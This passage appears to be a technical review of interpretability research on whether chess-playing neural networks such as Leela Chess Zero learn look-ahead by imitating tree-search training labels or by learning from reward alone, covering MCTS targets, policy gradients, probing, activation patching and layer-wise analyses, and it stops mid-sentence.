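# Experimental designs for separating copied search from emergent planning in neural networks

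## How a game-playing network learns from search or from reward

Neural networks can play board games well without searching through future positions. Such a network takes in the current position and gives each legal move a probability in one fixed pass of computation. Researchers who have examined the internals of some of these networks report that the networks look ahead, representing possible future moves or states and using those representations to choose the present move. The reason for this look-ahead is less clear. Some of the networks learned by imitating a search program, which looks ahead by design, so their look-ahead may come from the training labels rather than from any general pressure to play well.

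Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched the search off and studied the network alone. In one test position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. While the network was computing the knight move, its internal activity for h4, where the rook would land two turns later, had an unusually large influence on the result. The network appears to represent its own later move. But this version of Leela learned from the results of tree searches by an earlier Leela model, as Jenner and colleagues note in an appendix.

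To determine whether the search program caused the network's look-ahead, we need to know what the network receives from the search during training and what a network learns without a search program.

### Tree search with a policy and a value

Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, the program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its network $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable weights, has two outputs for a position $s$:

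$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The policy $\mathbf{p}$ lists a probability for every move. The value $v$ estimates the result of the game for the player to move, on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. A program can play the network's raw policy, without any search, by taking the most probable move in $\mathbf{p}$.

AlphaZero normally plays using Monte Carlo tree search guided by its network. The search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For each move $a$ from a position $s$, the tree stores the prior $P(s,a)$, which is the network's probability for the move; the number of simulations that have gone through the move, $N(s,a)$; and the average value of the positions those simulations reached, $Q(s,a)$.

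1. Selection: starting from the root, the search follows the move that has the best combination of average value and prior, and repeats this at each position until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: the search adds the new position to the tree and stores the network's priors for the moves available there.
3. Evaluation: the same pass of the network supplies $v$ for the new position. If the game has ended there, the rules supply the result instead.
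4. Backup: the search carries that value back along the path to the root. Each move on the path gains one visit and an updated average, with the sign flipped at every turn, since what is good for one player is bad for the other.

The selection step decides where the effort goes. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a typical rule, here slightly simplified:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

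$N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant, 1.5 in Braun's system. Suppose a position has had 100 visits. Move A has a prior of 0.5, 60 visits and an average value of 0.10, while move B has a prior of 0.1, 4 visits and an average value of 0.15. The second term is about 0.12 for A and 0.30 for B, so the totals are 0.22 and 0.45, and the next simulation goes to B even though the network gave A five times the probability. If simulations through B go badly, its average will fall, and its second term shrinks with each visit to B whatever the result.

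After the last simulation, the search converts the visit counts at the root into a distribution over moves, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which in the simplest case is each move's share of the visits. Braun gives the example of a move that wins a pawn and has a high prior. The search finds a dangerous reply, the move's average value drops, and most of the visits end up on a safer alternative. AlphaZero's search budget, the number of simulations it ran for each move, was 800 during training. Unlike the raw policy, the search has an exact copy of the rules, which it uses to work out the position that follows each move.

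Search makes game-playing networks much stronger. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) rated AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, with and without its search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) did the same for the chess networks of AlphaZero and Leela. Both papers used the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of the time.

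| Network | Raw policy (Elo) | With search (Elo) | Search per move | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Braun's network (chess) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 simulations | Braun |

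Only the AlphaZero and Leela rows use the same rating scale. The table also doesn't show whether the networks look ahead internally, because a raw policy could in principle reach any of these ratings with very many pattern-based rules about the current position.

### Training on search results

AlphaZero's training exploits the difference between $\mathbf{p}$ and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The program plays games against itself, using search for both sides, and stores for each position the visit shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the eventual result $z$. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss

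$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error between the predicted value and the result of the game. The second is the cross-entropy between the visit shares and the policy, which is smallest when the two are identical. The third keeps the weights small and is not relevant to the argument. In a position with three moves, the search might produce visit shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the network gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The cross-entropy is then about 1.01, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the shares. Training therefore raises the probability of the first move and lowers that of the second.

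The visit shares are a search target, meaning a training label computed by a search program, which we call the teacher search. The result $z$ can be read directly from the final position, so it is not a search target. Search still affects $z$ in AlphaZero's self-play, because the search chose the moves that led to that position.

The procedure is a loop that starts from random weights, when the network's priors and values are noise and the only reliable information comes from finished games, which the rules can score. Training on those results makes the values a little better. With better values and priors, the search explores more sensible lines, so its visit shares again improve on the network's probabilities, and the network then trains on those shares. Silver and colleagues' Go paper calls the search a "policy improvement operator" for this reason. AlphaZero played 44 million games of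 chess this way in training. The loop depends on the search producing move probabilities that differ from the network's. As Braun points out, searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's initial preference can add many positions to a dataset but little new information about which move to play.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same idea for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. Before using the apprentice to improve the expert, they tested plain imitation, with an expert that ran 10,000 simulations per move and used no neural network. One apprentice learned only the expert's chosen move, and another learned the share of visits the search gave each move. The two predicted the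 expert's move about equally well (47.0% and 47.7% error), but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo stronger, presumably because visit shares also carry information about which mistakes do little harm. After three more batches of data, that apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. So on a 9×9 Hex board, a network could match the strength of a 10,000-simulation search without searching itself, which makes it easy to suspect that something of the search has ended up inside the network.

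Search targets can also come from a separate system rather than a loop, and they need not be visit counts. Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela network that had learned from an earlier model's searches by ordinary supervised learning. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that relies on search, to estimate the winning chances of every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. Their largest network learned to predict those estimates and reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against human players on the website Lichess, without searching during play.

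In all of these systems, the network trains on the search's output, which is a share or a score for each move. The training data does not include the tree of positions behind that output. If the network does learn to look ahead, its internal procedure reproduces the search's output but need not resemble tree search.

### Training on reward alone

The alternative is to drop the search program and let the agent learn from how its own games turn out. At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$ according to its policy, and may receive a reward. The return $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. In chess the only reward might be the result at the end. The agent also keeps an estimate $V(s_t)$ of the return it can expect from the state. Writing $p_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the policy and $J$ for the average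 return, the basic policy-gradient formula is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\bigl(G_t - V(s_t)\bigr)\right]$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action taken more probable. The bracket, called the advantage, is how much better the outcome was than the agent expected. If the agent expected 0.2, a win gives an advantage of 0.8 and makes the action more likely, while a loss gives −1.2 and makes it less likely. Subtracting $V$ makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this type (Williams, 1992), plays a complete episode, computes the returns, and takes a small step in the direction given by the formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as supervised learning in which the labels are the agent's own actions, weighted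 by how well they turned out.

Reward gives a network much less information than a search target does. In the earlier position, the three moves had probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The network computes these probabilities from a raw score for each move, and the search target pushes the scores by an amount proportional to $\boldsymbol{\pi} - \mathbf{p}$, which is +0.3, −0.3 and 0. If an agent without search plays the second move and loses a game it had rated as even, the advantage is −1 and the pushes are +0.4, −0.5 and +0.1. The scores of the other two moves rise in proportion to their existing probabilities, although the game didn't test either move. A loss also counts against every move the agent made, including the good ones, and only averaging over many games separates the good moves from the bad. According to Anthony and colleagues, when a network learns from a search program, the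 search discovers plans and the network generalises them, whereas in standard deep reinforcement learning the network has to do both.

The rules of the environment determine which states the agent reaches, but they do not appear in the formula for the gradient, which involves only the policy's log probabilities. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the agent therefore needs no description of how the environment works.

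Agents that learn without such a description are called model-free. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines them as agents that lack an explicit world model, a component that predicts what actions will lead to. AlphaZero and the later program MuZero are not model-free, because AlphaZero searches using the exact rules and MuZero searches using a model learned from experience. The term describes only what the designers built in, so a model-free agent's network may still learn to predict consequences internally. Bush and colleagues report that one such agent, trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, forms plans.

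A search program can still influence a model-free network. The chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues contain no component for simulating future positions, yet every label they trained on came from Stockfish's search. The origin of look-ahead therefore depends on whether search was used to produce the labels.

### Probes, patching and ablation

Researchers cannot tell from playing strength whether a network looks ahead, so they have to examine what it computes before it chooses a move. The knight-and-rook puzzle from Jenner and colleagues can illustrate the three main tools. The Leela network they studied is a transformer, an architecture that handles its input in pieces, in this case the 64 squares of the board. At each of its 15 layers, the network holds a list of numbers for every square, called the square's activations. Attention weights set how much one square's activations draw on another's.

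A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For look-ahead in chess, the fact might be the square where the player's move after next will land, which is h4 in the puzzle. The probe has to be small because a large one could solve the chess problem by itself. A common check is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe does well only on the trained network, that network's activations contain information about h4, though the network may not use it.

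Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information stored at a particular square and layer. The researchers make a slightly altered version of the position, with a change on h6, that shifts Leela's choice of move. They run the network on both versions, then run the original again while overwriting one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered position. If the knight move loses much of its probability, the choice depended on something stored at that square and layer. In this puzzle, patching has the largest effect at h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. The usual measure is the drop in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a move with probability $p$; a drop of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to about 18%.

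Ablation removes part of a network's computation, typically by setting it to zero. One attention weight in Leela's twelfth layer controls how much information passes from h4, where the rook will land later, to g6, where the knight is about to land. Setting that weight to zero cuts one direct route from the later move to the present one. Almost any damage can make a network play worse, so the result means little without a comparison. Jenner and colleagues compared it with zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same group while leaving this one intact.

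### Why the origin of look-ahead matters

None of these tools shows where the look-ahead came from. A probe that finds h4 in Leela would work equally well whether the network learned look-ahead by imitating a search or because look-ahead wins games. This matters little to someone who only wants to know how Leela picks its moves.

Whether a network learned from search or from reward matters for a more general claim, that training for performance alone tends to produce planners because planning is a good way to perform well on hard enough tasks. Leela is weak evidence for that claim because its policy was trained to match move distributions computed by a planner, and looking ahead is an obvious way to match them. Supporting the claim requires cases in which no planner supplied the labels, such as the Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues, which learned from reward. But that agent also plays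 a different game from Leela and has a different architecture, so comparing the two can't show how much of Leela's look-ahead is due to the search behind its labels.

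## Copied search and emergent planning as rival explanations

### What the two terms mean

Look-ahead is a broader notion than search or planning. In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said the team behind the Leela study would ideally have found a clear search tree inside the network. The team settled for showing that the network represents its likely future moves and uses them to choose its current one. The network might start from an attractive checkmate two turns away and find the move that prepares it, or it might evaluate each candidate move by its best follow-up. Jenner said the experiments do not distinguish between these algorithms.

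Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence its actions. Search, as Jenner and colleagues use the word, also involves comparing several lines of play. In the post announcing their paper, Jenner describes a network that follows one promising line, finds that it fails, and falls back on a safe default move, which would be look-ahead but arguably not search.

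Copied search is look-ahead that a network developed because it trained on search targets. "Copied" refers only to the cause of the look-ahead. Emergent planning is planning inside a network that trained on reward alone.

Copied search is harder to establish than emergent planning because it implies that the same network, trained on the same game without search targets, would not have learned to look ahead. Researchers can confirm emergent planning in a single network by examining its internals and checking how it was trained, but to confirm copied search they need to compare the network with a second one trained without search targets. Until someone makes that comparison, Leela is only a candidate for copied search, since it might have learned to look ahead anyway.

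### Answers, procedure and positions

A network could learn from a search program in three ways. It could learn from the search's final move preferences. It could learn from the search procedure, including which positions the search visited, in what order, and how it passed their values back to the root. Or it could learn from positions reached by playing the moves the search chose.

AlphaZero-style training teaches the network the search's answers, recorded as each root move's share of the visits. A search with 800 simulations may evaluate several hundred positions, but if the root has 30 legal moves, the label has 30 numbers. In the knight-and-rook puzzle, the label would give most of the weight to the knight's move to g6 and would not include the rook's later move to h4. If the game continued that way, the position before the rook's move would enter the data as a separate example with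 its own label.

Search also affects which positions the network trains on. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that AlphaZero samples its opening moves from the search's probabilities and later plays the most visited move. Its games therefore follow lines that the search rated highly. The same is true of Leela, whose self-play games Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. Such games probably contain more positions from the middle of a sound sacrifice than games played by a weak player without search.

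Leela's network is never shown the search procedure. Some researchers have trained other networks on written-out search steps, and *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (2018) builds the search into the architecture. An MCTSnet expands a tree, stores a memory at each node, and reads its decision from the memory at the root, although its training labels are only the desired actions. Leela's network has neither written-out steps nor a built-in search, so if it carries out anything like a search, it must have learned the procedure from positions and answers.

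### The confound argument

The case against using Leela as evidence that good play requires planning has three premises:

1. Leela's network looks ahead.
2. A search program computed the network's policy labels by looking ahead.
3. Such labels might produce look-ahead where reward would not.

If all three hold, look-ahead in Leela cannot show that reward is enough to produce it.

The evidence that Leela looks ahead is good, but it covers a small set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, and tested one line of play in each. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and presents evidence that it considers several lines. One critic argues that Leela has only learned which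 multi-move tactics tend to work on which boards. If so, Leela does not look ahead, and it is not evidence for either account of how look-ahead originates.

One can measure how much the search adds to the labels. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move is Leela's top choice at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. They ran the self-play search from Leela's training on each puzzle, with the original settings, to see what label the network would have received.

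| | Puzzles Leela gets wrong at the last step | Puzzles Leela solves |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Median probability of the right move, raw policy | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Mean share of the search target on the right move | 93.1% | 95.3% |

For the puzzles Leela gets wrong, the label favors the right move almost entirely because of the search. These puzzles overstate the typical gap, since the researchers selected them for the network's errors, and the positions most likely never occurred in training. But they show that a search target can contain the result of looking ahead when the raw policy does not.

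The second premise is only partly true of Leela's training as a whole. Training the value output on game results adjusts the same 15 layers that the policy uses, and looking ahead helps a network predict who will win a tactical position. Some of Leela's look-ahead could therefore have come from game results, although a search chose the moves in those games.

The third premise is only that search labels *might* make the difference. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent learned to plan without them, which rules out the stronger claim that networks never do. That result may not carry over to chess, because the agent has a recurrent network, which carries its internal state from one step to the next, and plays a puzzle game with no opponent. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. A chess network trained on reward would refute the premise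 for chess if it looked ahead, and would support it if it played as well as Leela's raw policy without looking ahead.

Look-ahead in Leela is about equally likely whether learning it requires search labels or the task alone is enough, so finding it hardly changes the odds between the two explanations.

Leela is, however, evidence that a transformer of this size can represent look-ahead and that training can produce it. This makes it somewhat more plausible that training on reward could produce look-ahead too.

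### Two teachers with identical labels

The word "copied" suggests that something passes from the search into the network besides the labels and positions. Nothing can. Training is a function of the starting weights $\theta_0$, the examples in order, and the random choices $r$ made along the way:

$$\theta = T\bigl(\theta_0,\,(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n),\,r\bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is a position and $y_i$ its label. Suppose one teacher computes each label with an 800-simulation search, and another reads the same labels from a table. If everything on the right-hand side is the same, the two students end up with identical weights, so every probe or patching experiment gives the same result on both. A search can therefore affect the student only through the labels it produces and the choice of positions.

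The same reasoning applies to AlphaZero's loop if the teachers agree in every round. The loop is slightly more complicated because the student's weights help to compute the next round of labels, but if the teachers agree in the first round, the students are identical when the second begins, and the argument can be repeated for each later round.

An experimenter therefore cannot remove the influence of search by switching it off. If a new network learns to imitate Leela's raw policy, no search runs during its training, but its labels still derive from Leela's searches. A search-free comparison needs labels produced without search at any stage.

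The argument also suggests two experiments for separating the routes. One changes the labels while keeping the positions fixed, which tests the effect of the answers. The other changes who chose the positions while computing the labels in the same way, which tests the effect of the positions. It is still hard to see how anyone could do without search in practice. The table would have to favour a sacrifice where it works and reject it in a nearly identical position where it fails, and filling it in would seem to require working out the consequences somewhere.

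### Search targets as policy improvement

If only the content of the labels matters, the next thing to ask is how much it differs from what reward provides. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visit shares from AlphaZero's search approximate the solution of an optimisation problem that closely resembles those in search-free reinforcement learning:

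$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{y}}\left[\mathbf{q}^{\top}\mathbf{y} - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{y})\right], \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

The vector $\mathbf{q}$ holds the search's value for each move, $\mathbf{p}$ is the network's policy, and $\mathbf{y}$ ranges over all possible distributions over the moves. $N$ is the number of simulations, $|A|$ the number of moves, and $c$ the exploration constant from the selection rule. The first term is the average value of a move drawn from $\mathbf{y}$. The second is a penalty for departing from the network's policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The solution is

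$$\bar{\pi}(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\, p(a)}{\alpha - q(a)}$$

with $\alpha$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. As $N$ grows, $\lambda_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the solution depends more on the values and less on the original policy.

Grill and colleagues proved that each simulation goes to a move whose visit share (counting one extra visit per move) is no larger than its share in $\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}$, so the visit shares keep moving towards $\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}$. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes $\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}$ as essentially the policy at which every move has the same selection score.

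They also tested $\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}$ as a replacement training target in a scaled-down MuZero playing the Atari game Ms. Pacman. The new target accounted for most of a large improvement with 5 simulations per move, but made no noticeable difference with 50. This fits the theory, since visit shares are a coarse approximation when there are few visits.

Many search-free methods also maximise estimated value while limiting how much the policy changes. An algorithm that takes one gradient step towards the solution of such a problem, instead of jumping straight to it, follows a regularised policy gradient. In this respect, learning from search and learning from reward differ in degree.

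The main remaining difference is the source of $\mathbf{q}$. AlphaZero gets its values by simulating future positions, whereas a model-free agent estimates them from games it has played. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) combines a closed-form policy target with learned values and no search, in an algorithm called KLENT. By the identical-labels argument, simulation affects the student only by changing the numbers in its labels. A difference in degree could still determine whether look-ahead develops, if a network trained on weak or noisy signals learns simpler rules that work well enough.

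### A worked example with two moves

Suppose a position has two moves with true values of −0.5 and +0.5. The network gives the first move a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, even though the first is worse. A search makes 120 of its 800 visits to the first move and 680 to the second, so the search target is 0.15 and 0.85. The updates to the two logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, are therefore −0.65 and +0.65.

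The visit counts are illustrative. If the values stayed at exactly ±0.5 throughout the search, the selection rule would give this split only if $c$ were about 5.6. Braun's constant of 1.5 would give a split of about 33 to 767 and updates of about ±0.76.

For an agent learning from reward, the average value under the current policy is $0.8(-0.5) + 0.2(0.5) = -0.3$. The expected policy-gradient update for a logit is the move's probability times its advantage:

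$$0.8\,(-0.5+0.3) = -0.16, \qquad 0.2\,(0.5+0.3) = +0.16$$

Both signals push in the same direction, but the push from the search is about four times as large. It is also much steadier. If every game ends in a win or a loss, a value of −0.5 means winning 25% of the time and +0.5 means winning 75%. Single games then have these effects:

| Move played and result | Probability | Advantage | Update to the second move's logit |
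|---|---|---|---|
| First move, loss | 0.60 | −0.7 | +0.14 |
| First move, win | 0.20 | +1.3 | −0.26 |
| Second move, win | 0.15 | +1.3 | +1.04 |
| Second move, loss | 0.05 | −0.7 | −0.56 |

The average is +0.16, but a quarter of the games push the wrong way, and the standard deviation is about 0.42.

The formula from Grill and colleagues allows a direct comparison of the search and reward signals. With $c = 5.6$ and the values held fixed, $\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}$ is about 0.15 and 0.85 after 800 simulations, but 0.64 and 0.36 after 10. The update from the 10-simulation target is therefore about ±0.16, the same as the expected policy gradient. The exact match is a coincidence, and a real 10-simulation search would have less accurate values, but the update from a small enough search is no larger than the update from reward.

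The gap widens when the network gives a good move a low probability. If the second move's probability were 0.01, its expected policy-gradient update would fall to about 0.01, because the agent would almost never try it. If the search tried the move at least once, it would still give the move about 645 of the 800 visits, for an update of about 0.80. According to Sandmann and colleagues, Leela's training search does try every root move at least once in practice.

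This is the most concrete reason to take the third premise seriously. Good moves with low probabilities often look bad until the player works out what follows. Sacrifices are an example, and they feature in 87.3% of the puzzles that Leela gets wrong at the last step. Search targets put strong pressure on the network in these positions, while reward at first puts very little. But small updates accumulate, and each one makes the agent more likely to try the move again, so reward might produce the same look-ahead more slowly.

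Unlike game results, search targets inherit the errors of the network that guided the search. In 49 of the puzzles Leela gets wrong, the search target also misses the solution, mostly because the value output rates the position after the right move as losing. Neither search targets nor game results specify which future move makes the present one good, so the network has to learn that itself.

### Four hypotheses and their predictions

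Besides the search labels and the task, the architecture might explain look-ahead. A search repeats the same operation, which a recurrent network can do by reusing its weights. Leela's transformer has separate weights in each of its 15 layers. A reader commenting on the post by Jenner and colleagues suggested that this lack of weight sharing may make deeper look-ahead harder for chess transformers to learn. Recurrence doesn't seem to be strictly necessary, given the results on Leela and the evidence of planning that Bush and colleagues report in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, which isn't recurrent. But it could still make look-ahead much easier to learn.

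More than one of the hypotheses can also be true. For example, search labels might be necessary for a transformer but not for a recurrent network. The table gives the predictions of each hypothesis on its own. These predictions are for networks that play equally well, since a weak network might fail to look ahead simply because it is weak.

| Hypothesis | Same network and game, reward alone | More search behind the targets | Network that reuses its weights | Tactics absent from training |
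|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search labels are needed | Little or no look-ahead | More look-ahead | No look-ahead without search labels | Look-ahead still works |
| The task suffices | Look-ahead, perhaps later in training | Look-ahead sooner, but similar in the end | Look-ahead with either signal | Look-ahead still works |
| Repeated computation is what matters | Same result as with search labels | Little change | Much more look-ahead than with separate layers | Look-ahead still works |
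| There are only multi-move patterns | Similar probe and patching results for familiar patterns | More patterns, but no general mechanism | No special advantage | Probe and patching effects disappear |

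## Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a network trained on search results

Most of the detailed evidence on look-ahead in search-trained networks comes from one Leela network, T82. Each of its 15 layers has 24 attention heads, each with 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. Several teams have examined T82 and agree that it represents some of its own future moves. They have also found that it can represent the winning line and still play a different move.

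### Choosing positions that require look-ahead

A strong player can choose many chess moves using rules about the current board, so an experiment averaged over ordinary positions might detect very little look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore used a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, to select their puzzles. It has about 390,000 parameters, compared with roughly 100 million in Leela's T82 network. They discarded a puzzle if Little Demon 2 gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also required Little Demon 2 to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because the solver's next move is only predictable if the reply is.

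The researchers also used Little Demon 2 to choose the altered positions for activation patching. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred small changes, such as removing a pawn or moving a piece. They kept changes that took Leela's probability for the right move below 10% but hardly affected Little Demon 2. A simple rule that both networks have learned should give similar results on the original and altered boards. Patching between the two boards therefore mostly picks out computations that Leela performs and the weaker network doesn't.

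These studies count each side's moves separately, so the "third move" is the solver's second. Patching the square where the third move lands, in layer 10, lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to about 13%. In each puzzle, about 61 squares were neither altered nor the target of the first or third move. The largest effect among those squares averaged only 0.55 across puzzles.

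The team then patched the heads one at a time, and L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight was the one described earlier in the knight-and-rook puzzle, which carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The effect was smaller in most of the others, so L12H12 is probably only one of several routes for this information.

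L12H12 carries information back from a later move to the present one, and other heads seem to compute what the later move would achieve. The researchers found 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention follows how a knight, bishop or rook moves. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked the information leaving the third move's landing square in the heads for the piece that moved there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, all of which continued beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

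The final experiment used a probe trained to read the third move from Leela's activations. Given the first move's landing square, the probe scores every square as a possible landing square for the third move, then finds the square the piece came from. It reached 92% accuracy after layer 12, while the same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

All of these effects are weaker in positions where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the two squares are the same, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the selection. In puzzles where the squares differ, cutting the look-ahead weight in L12H12 matters less than cutting the other 4,095 weights together. In Jenner and colleagues' post about the paper, Jenner adds that the mechanisms seem much less common in randomly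 chosen positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal positions. The evidence for look-ahead is therefore strong for sacrifices with a forced reply, but much less certain for the rest of Leela's play.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz studied this dependence on the type of position by sorting puzzles according to which moves land on the same square. L12H12 matters most when the first two moves share a square and the third lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. When all three squares differ, no single head has a large effect. Some heads also behave differently when the line will soon end in checkmate.

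Cruz also looked further ahead, using about 2,200 puzzles with seven-move solutions. Probes read the fifth move less accurately than the third, and the seventh less accurately still, though better than on a random network. The count includes the opponent's moves, so "seven moves ahead" means three further moves by Leela after the one it is choosing. For the fifth move, patching had a strong effect when the line consisted of two captures on different squares followed by a move to a new square, but almost none for some other patterns. L12H12 contributes to the third, fifth and seventh moves, so Cruz suggested that Leela handles them similarly.

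Jenner and colleagues tested only the single best line. To test whether Leela considers more than one, Cruz used 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Altering the squares that matter to one line often made Leela switch to the other. We would expect this from a network that compares lines, but a network that scored each first move separately, by how well it fits a familiar tactic, might switch in the same way.

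*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that candidate moves in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, depend on largely separate computations. The researchers approximated each part of the network with a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units, called features, respond to one recognisable thing, such as an enemy knight or a square that an enemy rook defends. For each of the two moves BT4 gave the highest probability in a position, the researchers listed the 100 features that most influenced that probability.

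The two lists overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when BT4 strongly preferred one of the moves. In those confident positions, removing a feature changed later features on the same move's list by an average of 67%, but features on the other move's list by only 2%. So BT4 seems to evaluate its candidates in parallel. Many of the features describe the present board rather than a future one, so this parallel evaluation isn't necessarily search. In one of the additional positions they analyzed, Lin and colleagues did find the kind of look-ahead that Jenner's team had reported.

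### Right answers that disappear before the output

Sandmann and colleagues examined whether T82's look-ahead determines which move it plays. They used the logit lens to obtain a policy from every layer. To read layer 8, for example, they zeroed the contributions of all later layers and passed the remaining activations to the usual policy output. This readout needs no training, so it has no built-in bias toward the network's final answer.

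The policies get stronger with depth, but unevenly. In a tournament between them, the policy after layer 5 (counting from zero) was rated 993 Elo, the one after layer 10 was rated 1,082, and the one after layer 13 was rated 1,670. The complete network was rated 2,268. Its move choices can also change completely between layers. In one puzzle whose solution is a knight sacrifice, the early layers mostly favor captures, layers 9 and 10 favor a queen check that loses the queen, and layer 12 favors a rook move. The sacrifice's probability is 28% after layer 12, 49% after layer 13 and 88% in the output.

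In the 8,648 puzzles described earlier, which the researchers call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranks first and then drops. The researchers chose these puzzles in nearly the same way as Jenner's team. They included a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. Leela could therefore finish the winning line, even though it did not choose the first move. Nearly half of the lines end in checkmate.

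The look-ahead experiments gave similar results on these forgotten puzzles and on solved ones. The third move's landing square was again unusually important in the middle and late layers. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, cutting the single look-ahead weight in L12H12 had a larger effect than cutting all the other weights in that head.

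A middle layer could still rank the right move first by luck, or because it generally favors checks and captures. To find out how often the ranking depended on look-ahead, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move ranked first after the second-to-last layer. Cutting the L12H12 weight removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other weights in the head instead. Cutting the L12H12 weight together with the corresponding weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. They consider these figures lower bounds, since the information can travel by other routes. The results show that look-ahead supported the right move in a large minority of these puzzles, but don't settle whether it did in the rest.

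The solution usually disappears in the last feed-forward step, the part of a layer that processes each square separately. The right move still ranks first just before that step in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles. The solutions are mostly checks and captures, but Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases.

This suggested to the team that a general preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. To measure such a preference, they used scores from an older version of Stockfish for properties such as king safety and threats. If $c(s)$ is the score of the present position and $c(s_m)$ the score after move $m$, a layer's preference for the property is the average change its policy would bring about:

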